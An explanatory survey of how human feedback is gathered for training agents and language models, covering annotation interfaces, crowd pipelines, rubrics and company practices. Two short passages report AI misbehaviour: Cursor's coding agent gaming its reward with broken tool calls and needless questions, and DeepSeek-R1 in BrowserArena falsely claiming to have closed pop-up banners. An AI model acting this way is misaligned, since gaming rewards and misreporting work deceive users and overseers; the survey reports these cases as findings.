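Comparisons can also become more productive when people compare two groups of clips at once, as in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025). Software arranges the agent's behaviours in a circular chart, with similar ones close together. The user selects two groups, watches the clips side by side, moves any that don't belong and picks the better group.

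If one group has five clips and the other has eight, the software creates eight comparisons from this one decision, using each clip at least once. It could create 40 by pairing every clip in one group with every clip in the other, but when Kompatscher and colleagues tried this, the agents often got stuck with mediocre behaviour.

Comparing groups of clips can introduce a new kind of error. If one group contains clips worth 5 and 3 and the other contains clips worth 4 and 2, the first group is better on average. But if the software pairs the 3 with the 4, it wrongly records the 3 as better. To reduce such errors, users can move outliers, and the software suggests groups whose clips its reward models rate with similar certainty.

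The interface also taught robots new tricks:

| Robot | Behaviour | Comparisons | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Standing up and sitting | 601 | About 35 minutes |
| Walker | Doing the splits | 616 | 40 minutes |
| Hopper | Double backflip | 1,032 | 34 minutes |

The Hopper session produced about 30 comparisons a minute, roughly twice the minimum rate implied by OpenAI's 2017 backflip experiment. In all three cases, Kompatscher and colleagues gave the feedback themselves.

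In a separate evaluation with experts, the groupwise interface yielded 86.7% more preferences than pairwise comparison. This figure counts the preferences the software creates, not the decisions people make. If each decision creates eight preferences, people could reach that figure with less than a quarter as many decisions as in pairwise comparison. Eight preferences from one decision are also less informative than eight independent ones, because a mistake about the groups can affect them all.

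A simulation tested whether the extra comparisons improve the agent. Kompatscher and colleagues simulated three kinds of user in six environments, with five runs each. One compared pairs that the software chose, one compared groups that the software chose, and one picked the groups. The final rewards for the three robots were:

| Robot | Pairs | Groups chosen by software | Groups chosen by the user |
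|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,221 ± 471 | 1,754 ± 851 | 2,053 ± 443 |
| HalfCheetah | 579 ± 195 | 1,372 ± 799 | 1,269 ± 1,583 |
| Walker | 92 ± 155 | 118 ± 268 | 603 ± 642 |

Across all six environments, letting the user choose groups raised the normalized reward by 69% over pairs, a statistically significant difference. Groups chosen by software raised it by 41%, which was not significant. The software method produced the most comparisons, 1,209 on average against 690 for user-chosen groups and 400 for pairs, so the number of comparisons alone doesn't explain the results.

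However, the simulated user that picked groups had access to the true rewards and used them to spread the comparisons evenly from bad behaviour to good. A real person has to find such groups by looking through the chart, so the 69% is better read as the gain from choosing groups well than as what an average annotator would achieve.

### Adding reasons

A comparison doesn't record why someone preferred a clip. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026), annotators compared routes of a simulated off-road robot and also ticked reasons for their choice, such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness". From 350 labelled queries, the reward model learned to predict both the choice and the reasons. The two predictions share part of the network, so the reasons can influence which features the reward depends on.

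The robot then learned from the environment's own reward plus the human one, which had a weight of 0.1 or 0.2. Nayak and colleagues also tested regularization, a penalty for rewards that are large or change abruptly between timesteps. Three annotators judged the resulting routes without knowing which agent had produced them:

| Reward model trained on | Goals reached (weight 0.1) | Preferred by annotators (0.1) | Goals reached (weight 0.2) | Preferred by annotators (0.2) |
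|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 66.7% | 33.1% | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| Comparisons and reasons | 73.3% | 65.4% | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Comparisons and regularization | 75.0% | 68.3% | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| All three | 78.3% | 67.2% | 73.3% | 80.0% |

Comparisons with reasons clearly worked better than comparisons alone, but regularization, which takes no human effort, helped at least as much. Once Nayak and colleagues had added regularization, reasons no longer made annotators like the routes better, and their effect on reaching the goal was positive at one weight and negative at the other. A laboratory should therefore try regularization before asking annotators for reasons. Reasons may still help show what a reward model has learned or identify annotators who misread the instructions.

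### Showing explanations to annotators

Explanations can also go from the agent to the annotator, as with THEMIS's saliency maps. Chouliaras and colleagues didn't test the maps with people, so their work doesn't show whether the maps improve feedback, are worth the extra time it takes to study them, or might mislead annotators.

In Breakout, for example, a map could mislead an annotator by highlighting the ball just before the agent misses it. The annotator might give the agent credit for watching the ball and prefer that clip to a better one. To test for this, a researcher could show two groups the same pairs of clips with known answers, one group with maps and the other without, and compare their accuracy and response times.

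## Using general annotation software for agent behaviour

A laboratory that only wants comparisons may not need a purpose-built toolkit. General annotation software for labelling photographs, recordings and text has many of the same features. Annotators log in to their own accounts and work through a queue of tasks, and a template determines what each task looks like. Some products also let a researcher set how many people answer each task (the overlap) and have a reviewer check the answers before export.

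### Label Studio, Argilla and pykoi

Label Studio, developed by the company HumanSignal, accepts video as well as text, images and audio. It has a free edition and two paid ones, which differ as follows in HumanSignal's *Compare Label Studio Editions*:

| Function | Free edition | Paid editions |
|---|---|---|
| Video, templates, import and export | Yes | Yes |
| Programming interface and webhooks (automatic messages to other programs) | Yes | Yes |
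| Separate roles for annotators, reviewers and managers | No | Yes |
| Assigning tasks to particular annotators | No | Yes |
| Setting the overlap | No | Yes |
| Reviewers and agreement scores | No | Yes |
| Charts of each annotator's performance | No | Enterprise only |

The functions missing from the free edition matter most for crowd work. Without roles, a crowd worker gets the same access to the project as the researcher. Without an overlap setting, a researcher who wants three answers per query needs a workaround, such as running three copies of the free edition and assigning a third of the annotators to each. In August 2026, HumanSignal's *Why Label Studio Enterprise* still listed overlap and review as paid functions.

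Label Studio is licensed under Apache 2.0, according to DepScope's third-party package record, *label-studio*. HumanSignal still maintains the software and released version 1.23 in March 2026 (Label Studio, *Release notes*).

Argilla belongs to Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Since version 2.3, researchers have been able to design part of the labelling page in HTML and JavaScript (ecosyste.ms, *Recent Releases of argilla*). The developers' example puts two images side by side under a prompt, and the same method should work for two video players. Later versions added webhooks that report each completed record and a button that exports a dataset to Hugging Face's site.

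Argilla also has an Apache 2.0 licence, but its development seems to have stalled. Ecosyste.ms' *argilla* dates the latest release to around March 2025, and PyPI still offered the same version, 2.8.0, in September 2026. A laboratory starting a new project would probably be safer with Label Studio.

pykoi is a Python library for improving language models, again under Apache 2.0. It saves people's chats with a model and their rankings of its answers, then fine-tunes a model on them. It combines collection and training in one package, but its documentation covers only text, so it would be of little use for a simulated walker.

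### Comparing two clips in Label Studio

Suppose a researcher wants to ask about the two walker clips from before, the fast stumble (A) and the slow, steady walk (B). Label Studio's *Pairwise* tag lets annotators select one of two videos, but it has no "equal" answer. The `Choices` tag, which Label Studio's *Video Classification* template uses for a single clip, can offer all three answers:

```
<View>
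  <Header value="Which robot walks better?"/>
  <View style="display: flex;">
    <Video name="clip1" value="$video1"/>
    <Video name="clip2" value="$video2"/>
  </View>
  <Choices name="answer" toName="clip1">
    <Choice value="First"/>
    <Choice value="Second"/>
    <Choice value="Equal"/>
  </Choices>
</View>
```

The names after the dollar signs refer to entries in the data that the researcher imports for each task. In a real project, the first two entries would hold the full addresses of the video files:

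```
{"video1": "clip_a.mp4",
 "video2": "clip_b.mp4",
 "segment1": {"run": 17, "first": 400, "last": 599},
 "segment2": {"run": 52, "first": 100, "last": 299}}
```

The page never displays the last two entries. They are there because Label Studio exports each task's data together with the answers, so the researcher can later find the states and actions behind each clip. A shortened export for this task looks like this:

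```
{"data": { the four entries above },
 "annotations": [
   {"completed_by": 4,
    "lead_time": 6.2,
    "result": [{"from_name": "answer",
                "value": {"choices": ["Second"]}}]}]}
```

Annotator 4 spent 6.2 seconds on the task and preferred clip B. Uni-RLHF's published record formats include neither the annotator nor the response time. A short program turns the export into the two segments and label that a reward model needs:

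```
labels = {"First": (1, 0), "Second": (0, 1), "Equal": (0.5, 0.5)}

def cut(s):
    return recordings[s["run"]][s["first"] : s["last"] + 1]

triples = []
for task in export:
    a = cut(task["data"]["segment1"])
    b = cut(task["data"]["segment2"])
    for annotation in task["annotations"]:
        answer = annotation["result"][0]["value"]["choices"][0]
        triples.append((a, b, labels[answer]))
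```

For this task, the program stores timesteps 400 to 599 of run 17, timesteps 100 to 299 of run 52, and the label (0, 1). The annotation software's export fields can change between versions, so the researcher should test the program on one answered task before recruiting anyone.

### What the researcher still has to write

Label Studio supplies the page and the database. The researcher has to write the rest:

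- **Rendering.** Label Studio plays video files but can't run a simulator, so the researcher needs a program that replays segments as THEMIS does. The walker's 17 numbers omit its horizontal position, so the program also has to fill in a value, such as zero.
- **Segment indices.** If annotators mark moments in a clip, the researcher has to convert frames to timesteps. With one frame for every five timesteps, frame 24 of clip A is timestep 400 + 24 × 5 = 520. The walker then moves at its real speed at 25 frames per second, but Label Studio's *Video* tag assumes 24 unless the researcher changes the setting.
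- **New queries.** In online collection, a program has to take fresh segments from the agent, choose pairs and import them as tasks. The Enterprise edition's active-learning function doesn't replace this program, because somebody still has to create the clips.
- **Returning the labels.** A webhook can notify the training program of each new answer. The program then has to convert the answer, decide when to retrain the reward model and recompute the stored rewards.

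A laboratory with a fixed dataset does not need new queries and can convert all the answers at the end, which makes general annotation software much more attractive for offline collection.

### Hiring a crowd to teach flips

Toloka's *Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* is an undated tutorial with code for the whole loop. The goal is to teach Hopper, the one-legged robot, to do flips. The tutorial follows Christiano and colleagues' 2017 paper and uses *imitation*, the library that also supplies RLHF-Blender's reward networks. Toloka runs a marketplace for small online jobs, so it has a commercial interest in making the method look easy.

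The training program requests 9,000 comparisons over 12 million timesteps, mostly in batches of 100. For each batch, it records the clips, uploads them to cloud storage and creates the tasks on Toloka. It then checks once a minute whether the workers have finished, and the agent doesn't train until they have, unlike in Uni-RLHF's online mode.

Toloka recommends several checks on the workers:

- Workers must speak English and answer at least 80% of ten practice questions correctly on the first try. A wrong answer brings up a hint.
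- The page accepts an answer only after the worker has played both clips.
- The system bans people who answer too fast or often disagree with the majority.
- Three to five workers answer each query, and the program keeps the majority's choice.

The program includes no questions with known answers after the practice questions. If many workers misunderstand the instructions in the same way, the majority vote will preserve their mistake.

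Toloka suggests paying $0.01 to $0.02 for a page of five comparisons but gives no total cost. The 9,000 comparisons fill 1,800 pages, each completed by three to five workers, so the workers would receive $54 to $180 in total. At four seconds per comparison, a worker would earn only $1.80 to $3.60 an hour.

OpenAI taught the same kind of robot a backflip with 900 queries, compared with about 9,000 in the tutorial. Part of the difference may be that the tutorial's simpler query sampler picks pairs at random, whereas Christiano and colleagues used disagreement sampling. The program also sets aside a third of the comparisons to check whether the reward model is memorizing answers, which leaves about 6,000 for training. Several Toloka workers answer each comparison, so they give 27,000 to 45,000 answers in total.

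The code has a bug in how it handles clips that fail to load. Workers can answer "A", "B" or "Failed to load", but the program treats every majority answer other than "A" as a preference for B. If a clip fails to load for most workers, the reward model therefore learns to rate B higher. Anyone copying the code should change it to drop such pairs.

Toloka shows the result of one run but gives no success rate or comparison with another method. The tutorial is most useful as a working example of how to connect a marketplace to a training program.

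### Agents that leave a readable log

General annotation software is better suited to language models that use tools or operate a computer. A typical step in such an agent's log contains the model's reasoning, an action such as a web search, and the result, sometimes with a screenshot. Annotators can view the log without a simulator, and the step number can serve as the segment index.

Potato, a general annotation tool, displays agent logs and supports several annotators per task, agreement statistics and crowdsourcing. It is free, runs on a laboratory's own server and needs only a configuration file, according to Potato's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Annotators can judge a whole run, rate one step, highlight a false claim or compare two agents. Potato's *Agent Evaluation Guide* lists more than a dozen log formats it can import, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and LangChain.

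Label Studio can also show a log as a series of paragraphs and attach each judgment to a particular tool call, according to one of its guides. Only the paid editions include a more convenient interface, which has a rating for every step, tags for types of failure and a box for written criticism.

Researchers have also built platforms where people compare these agents on tasks of their own. *Deep Research Comparator* (2025) covers agents that search for information and write reports. A user submits a question, watches two anonymous agents work and votes for the better report. The user can also upvote or downvote any step or highlighted passage.

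*CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026) describes a similar platform for agents that operate a desktop. Two agents attempt the same task at the same time on identical virtual computers, and a judge compares replays without knowing which agent is which. Three judges review a random share of tasks so that the platform can measure agreement. Failed runs can become training environments with a reproducible starting point, the original instruction and an automatic grader. Kovuru and Jannu work for the company that makes CoArena, and they state that none of their figures measures a deployed system. The paper therefore presents a design and offers no evidence yet that people judge desktop work reliably.

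### BrowserArena

In *BrowserArena*, Anupam, Brown and colleagues (2025) collected users' judgments of agents that browse the open web, and they published their code. A user enters a task, and the platform gives it to two randomly chosen language models, each with its own browser. The user then sees both answers, an animation of each browser and the log of steps, and votes for the left agent, the right agent or a tie.

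Before each step, the agent writes down its goal for that step. Users mark whether the step achieved that goal and, if it didn't, explain what went wrong. These judgments are more specific than a vote on the whole run, though a step can achieve its goal without helping with the task.

Anupam and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. They approved 213 responses but discarded 104 because of outages, logging problems and invalid answers, leaving 109 from 98 people. A response typically took about 35 minutes and paid $4.70, or around $8 an hour. If they paid for every approved response, each usable one cost about $9.

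Applying the Bradley-Terry formula to the votes put DeepSeek-R1 first among five models, even though it was the only one that couldn't process screenshots. The five models form ten pairs, so each pair was compared only about 11 times, too few for a precise ranking.

The judgments of individual steps revealed problems that the ranking doesn't show. Anupam and colleagues grouped users' complaints and found three recurring difficulties: solving captchas, closing pop-up banners and going directly to a web address. They then built a separate set of tasks for each. DeepSeek-R1 consistently reported that it had closed banners it couldn't detect. A reward model trained only on the overall votes would have favoured this agent without learning that its reports were false.

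### How far people agree about web agents

For 25 of the tasks, Anupam and colleagues showed the same pairs of runs to new annotators and collected 165 more votes. The new majority matched the original vote in 63.2% of cases, and individual annotators agreed with each other 57.6% of the time. Most of the disagreement concerned ties. With ties excluded, the majority matched every original vote and agreement between individuals rose to 83%. Annotators seem to differ mainly in how much better one run must be before they name it the winner.

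The sample may be even smaller than it looks. With 25 tasks, each counts for 4%, so a result of 63.2% is impossible, but 12 out of 19 rounds to that figure.

Anupam and colleagues also asked two models that can read images, GPT-4o and o4-mini, to judge the runs. GPT-4o matched the original votes 68% of the time and o4-mini 58%. By this measure GPT-4o did slightly better than the new human majority, although the paper reports a sizable gap between the models and people. That gap may appear only when ties are left out. GPT-4o improved to 79% when it saw the log without the animation, but on 19 tasks that would be a difference of two. Both models are now old, so these results are weak evidence about current ones.

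BrowserArena ranks agents but doesn't train them. Training would require many more comparisons and a reward model that takes the logs as input. At $9 each, the 2,000 comparisons that Uni-RLHF usually collects per task would cost about $18,000. Most of that would pay for inventing tasks, waiting for the agents and checking every step. The new annotators, who only compared finished runs, took 57 seconds per vote on average. At $8 an hour, that is about 13 cents a vote, so a lab that already has the logs could collect 2,000 votes for roughly $250.

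## How company pipelines differ

Companies that train language models use much the same loop as the toolkits, with written answers instead of clips. But a company can employ annotators for months and keep collecting their feedback on its newest model, whereas the toolkits' developers have mostly collected labels once or not at all.

### A million comparisons in weekly batches

Meta collected over a million comparisons for its chat model in 14 weekly batches, according to *Llama 2* (2023). That averages about 71,000 a week, more than the 62,000 queries in all of Uni-RLHF's datasets combined.

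Meta drew the answers from better models as training went on, which made them harder for annotators to compare. The share of pairs marked "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply, and the share marked "significantly better" fell. The same would happen with an agent learning to walk, since an early pair of clips might show a fall and a step, while a later pair might show two clean strides.

Uni-RLHF keeps ties, but companies have treated these close comparisons differently. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' documents, quotes a 2022 paper in which Anthropic's researchers dropped ties and the weakest preferences and gave every remaining comparison equal weight. Such a rule discards more paid answers as the model improves.

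Meta also updated its models weekly when it collected comparisons about images for *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Annotators rated pairs on a seven-level scale and could correct mistakes in the answer they preferred. Corrections were optional because they took time that could have gone into more comparisons. Meta also made comparisons without annotators by having a language model insert subtle errors into good answers, for example by changing an object or a calculation, and storing the altered answer as the rejected one. Metz and colleagues instead make a comparison by improving a bad segment.

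With Uni-RLHF's online mode, annotators can label a changing agent's new behavior sooner than Meta's did, but Yuan and colleagues used the mode only for the front flips. The labels in their published datasets are for fixed recordings, so none apply to an agent that had learned from earlier labels.

### Feedback from ordinary use

The fastest documented training cycle uses no annotators. Cursor, which makes a code editor, turns users' reactions to its coding agent into rewards and produces a new version every five hours. It also trains its suggestion model, which handles over 400 million requests a day, on whether users accept or reject its suggestions.

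This is mostly implicit feedback in Metz and colleagues' terms, because users accept a suggestion to get their work done, not to grade it. The company reported modest gains from its own measurements. According to a summary on daily.dev, the agent's edits survived 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

The agent also learned to exploit loopholes by issuing broken tool calls to avoid negative rewards and asking unnecessary questions to put off edits. A person comparing two complete attempts could mark down both habits, which suggests one reason to keep asking people for explicit judgments even when implicit signals are plentiful.

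### Choosing and checking annotators

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for the project after giving candidates a screening test. It then trained the contractors, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered their questions in a shared chat room.

The screened contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, which took no screening test and supplied no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. Screening therefore didn't produce higher agreement, though it may have had other benefits, since contractors can agree with each other and still misunderstand what the company wants.

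During training, OpenAI's contractors put helpfulness to the user first, but in the final evaluations OpenAI asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Merging the answers from the two stages would create false disagreements, as with the two sets of instructions for the walker.

OpenAI's earlier WebGPT is a closer match to the toolkits because it was an agent, a language model that searched and read web pages to answer questions. *WebGPT* (2021) gives unusual detail about its 56 contractors. They completed a paid trial of a few hours, during which OpenAI checked their work by hand, and were paid by the hour rather than per task. Five of them supplied about half the data, which OpenAI could see only because it knew which contractor had done each task.

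The researchers also completed about 100 comparison tasks themselves and gave the same tasks to every labeller. Agreement was 74% between researchers and labellers and 73% between labellers, counting half an agreement when one person chose a tie and the other picked a winner. Uni-RLHF's 98% on the left-turn task isn't comparable, because it describes filtered labels on a task with clear rules.

A WebGPT comparison took about ten minutes, so the 100 shared comparisons took each labeller around 17 hours. At four seconds each, 100 comparisons of a walking robot's behaviour would take under seven minutes.

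### Programs and models as judges

Since then, developers have found several ways to train language models with fewer human comparisons. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) distinguishes rewards based on human feedback, on automatic checks and on rubrics.

Automatic checks suit mathematics and programming, where a program can compare an answer with a known solution or run the code. People don't have to judge each answer, but they still have to decide what to reward besides correctness, such as style or length. Cursor's Composer 2.5, for example, earned rewards for brevity and elegance as well as success, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

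For a robot, an automatic check is a hand-written reward, and it has the same limits that led researchers to ask people for feedback. Automatic checks therefore replace crowd comparisons only for the part of a task that a formula can measure.

Language models can also compare answers. In *TaP* (2025), at least five models judge every pair of answers, and the software combines their scores. Few laboratories could afford to have five people judge every pair. But models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, just as people in a crowd can. Model feedback greatly reduces the number of comparisons people make, but people are still needed to check whether the models' judgments match their own.

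### Written rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer. A language model checks each criterion, and the software combines the results into one reward. Here is an invented rubric for the two walker clips used earlier, the fast stumble (A) and the slow, steady walk (B):

| Criterion | Points | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never looks about to fall | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Moves both legs freely | 2 | 0 | 2 |
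| Travels more than five metres | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 1 | 5 |

Dividing each score by the maximum gives rewards of 0.17 for A and 0.83 for B. If the first two criteria had been worth one point each and distance five, A would have won by 0.71 to 0.29. People now choose the criteria and their weights instead of judging individual clips.

Uni-RLHF's instructions for the walker are already close to a rubric, but Yuan and colleagues gave them to crowd workers to interpret, whereas a rubric pipeline gives its rules to a model that acts as the judge. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* notes that the reward then depends strongly on the quality of the judge. For the walker, the judge would have to recognize a stumble in a video.

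Some evidence suggests that rubrics work better than comparisons. *JudgmentBench* (2026) cites reports that models trained with rubrics followed instructions better than models trained with a preference-based reward model. In expert fields, however, researchers have rarely been able to compare the two fairly, because they lacked rubrics and preferences from the same experts on the same tasks.

Rubrics can also be trained on human comparisons instead of replacing them. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), a model learns to write a separate rubric for each question, and its main reward comes from human comparisons of research reports. When the model was trained on that reward alone, scores from its rubrics matched people's preferences in just under 65% of held-out pairs, where guessing would give 50%. General rubrics written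 by people did worse.

*LegalRewardBench* (2026) shows how much human work can remain:

1. Legal annotators write the rubric.
2. A program scores tasks with a checkable answer, such as predicting a sentence, and a language model scores the rest.
3. The software forms pairs with a clear but not trivial difference in score.
4. An annotator checks each pair, and the dataset keeps it only if the person agrees with the automatic preference.

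The last step makes the labels cleaner but removes every case where the expert and the machine disagreed. Those cases would be the most useful for finding faults in the rubric.

Some projects combine all these signals. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) uses fixed rules to add up scores from a rubric, an overall judgment and code-based checks, but has no method for resolving severe disagreements between them. Three ordinary users did its human check, which the paper calls small-scale.

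### From crowds to experts

Companies increasingly pay professionals to write the rubrics. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026) retells a feature by Josh Dzieza in The Verge about these workers. It attributes the shift to the limits of ratings, which had produced chatbots that sounded clever but weren't reliable enough. Programming was an exception because software could test the code. AI companies then paid professionals billions of dollars to define good work in fields without such tests.

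One worker, identified by the pseudonym Katya, joined a project of several hundred people through Mercor, a company that sells training data. The workers invented questions, wrote ideal answers and listed detailed criteria for judging answers. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the result. Managers never named the client. When the project ended abruptly, Mercor offered Katya a job rating chatbot conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions, which shows that human ratings are still in use.

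Pay varies widely. Recruiters have advertised $400 an hour for civil-rights lawyers and up to $120 an hour for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, which cites Bloomberg. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports Mercor's claim that it pays 30,000 contractors a total of over $4 million a day, which averages about $133 per contractor if both figures are right.

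High pay doesn't guarantee careful work. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications expert whose client sharply cut the time allowed per task and withheld pay for anything that took longer. One anonymous account can't show how common this is, but such limits encourage workers to rush, unlike WebGPT's hourly wage.

### Robots that learn from takeovers

Robotics companies must judge and correct physical behaviour, which is the same problem the toolkits address. Physical Intelligence has published one of the most detailed accounts of how it does this. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes RECAP, a method for training a robot model that takes camera images and a written command and outputs movements. In tests, a two-armed robot folded laundry, made espresso and assembled cardboard boxes.

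The robot first learns from human demonstrations. It then attempts the task, and people label each attempt as a success or a failure. During some attempts, an expert watches and takes over when the robot makes a mistake. HIPPO Gym lets people take over simulated agents in the same way through a browser.

A success label covers minutes of movement and doesn't show which actions helped. To estimate this, the software trains a network, the value function, to predict how many timesteps remain until the task is done. Suppose it predicts 100 steps, and ten steps later it predicts 80. The robot got 20 steps closer in ten steps, so the advantage is 100 − 80 − 10 = +10. If the robot fumbles instead and the prediction rises to 130, the advantage is 100 − 130 − 10 = −40.

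The software marks each action "positive" if its advantage exceeds a threshold for the task, and "negative" otherwise. The model trains on all the actions, with these marks as an extra input. While the robot works, the software always supplies "positive" to prompt the model for the better kind of action. None of these steps uses comparisons.

Actions from a human takeover always count as positive. Amin and colleagues call this reasonable if experts always give good corrections, but acknowledge that experts can't guarantee consistent quality. Takeovers are meant to fix large mistakes. They interrupt the robot and don't teach it subtle improvements such as speed, so the robot refines the rest of its behavior through its own attempts.

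The results are substantial:

| Task | New attempts per round | Result |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 300, without takeovers | 50% more items per hour after two rounds |
| Box assembly | 600 alone and 360 with takeovers | Twice as many boxes per hour after two rounds |
| One T-shirt, collar up | 600, without takeovers | 97% success after two rounds |

On the espresso and varied laundry tasks, the robot completed more than twice as many tasks per hour as it had after learning from demonstrations, and failed about half as often. Box assembly got slower after the first round and improved only after the second, so a laboratory that stopped after the first round would have judged the method a failure.

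The experiments don't show how much the takeovers contributed. Performance improved without them in both laundry experiments in the table, and there is no comparison without them for the box task. But the human success labels were essential in every experiment. Raters judged each attempt on several aspects of quality, and the software combined their answers.

The company tested its own product, and its two accounts of the results differ in places. The paper reports 13 hours of uninterrupted espresso making, while Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6* (2025), a web page for general readers, gives 18 hours (5:30 am to 11:30 pm). The page also claims that the espresso success rate more than doubled. Since the final rate was above 90%, failures would have fallen from over half of attempts to under a tenth. The paper reports only that failures halved, which is the safer figure to rely on.

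Like Meta, Physical Intelligence works in rounds, collecting a batch of data and retraining before it starts again. If every attempt took the full ten minutes allowed per box, the 1,920 attempts in two rounds would take 320 robot-hours, plus the time people spend resetting, labeling and taking over from the robot.

*Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), by another team, adapts the method to humanoid robots in shops, again with an operator who steps in only when necessary.

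RLHF-Blender's format could store such a takeover, but nobody could enter one through a web form. This robot receives commands 50 times a second for two six-jointed arms and two grippers, so a ten-second takeover contains 500 actions of 14 numbers each. Toolkits would need to connect to a remote-control device, and crowdworkers would need training to operate it.

### What companies disclose

Anthropic's recent documents contain far less about annotators than the InstructGPT and WebGPT papers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has a one-paragraph section on crowd workers. According to the section, workers from data platforms help with preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, and Anthropic requires fair pay and safe working practices. The section doesn't include the number of workers or judgments, the names of the platforms, the selection procedure or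 an agreement rate. ConductAtlas quotes the same paragraph from the card for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8.

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The requirement took effect in August 2025 for new models, and providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*.

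Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the same model lists preference data for text and images, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, data from employees' use of internal models, and synthetic data. It contains no information about who gave the preferences or how anyone checked them, and the form does not require any. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) explain in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* that the law behind the form aims to help people exercise rights such as copyright and data protection.

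The law has had limited success even on its own terms. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* found 80 summaries, many of them vague or incomplete, and identified 46 models without one. The contractors can't provide the missing information because they work under heavy non-disclosure agreements, as Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) reports.

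### Gaps of money and gaps of design

The time each judgment takes matters more than the number of judgments. A million comparisons of short robot clips, at four seconds each, would take about 1,100 hours and cost around $9,000 in wages at $8 an hour. A million comparisons at WebGPT's ten minutes each would take 167,000 hours and cost $7.5 million at $45 an hour, the minimum a recruiter advertised to Katya. University laboratories could therefore collect far more comparisons of short walking clips than they have, but they can't match companies on long tasks, expert rubrics or hundreds of hours with real robots.

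Other gaps, such as the lack of annotator identifiers and repeated labels, cost very little to fix. If all 100 Uni-RLHF workers had answered the same 100 walker queries, as WebGPT's labellers did with their shared tasks, the extra work would have taken about 11 hours and cost less than $100 at $8 an hour.

Continuous collection is also mainly a design choice when the agent runs in a simulator. Instead of buying 2,000 labels at once, a laboratory could buy them in four rounds of 500, training an agent after each round and asking annotators about its clips in the next, though someone would have to bring the annotators back each time.

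A research group has little reason to pay someone to maintain a toolkit's code once the paper is out, but Cursor has to keep its collection system running because its product depends on it.

A clear advantage of the toolkits is that outsiders can check the work. Readers can see the gap in Uni-RLHF's driving rules and the errors in its tables only because Yuan and colleagues published their instructions and detailed results. No outsider could find comparable errors in the preference data behind Claude Opus 5 from a single paragraph describing it.

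Open labels also allow researchers to test the newer methods without new annotators. A researcher could give Uni-RLHF's walker rules and clips to a model that can process video, measure how often it agrees with the crowd, and record which clips they disagree on. That would show whether a written rubric and a model judge can replace paid comparisons of robot behaviour.
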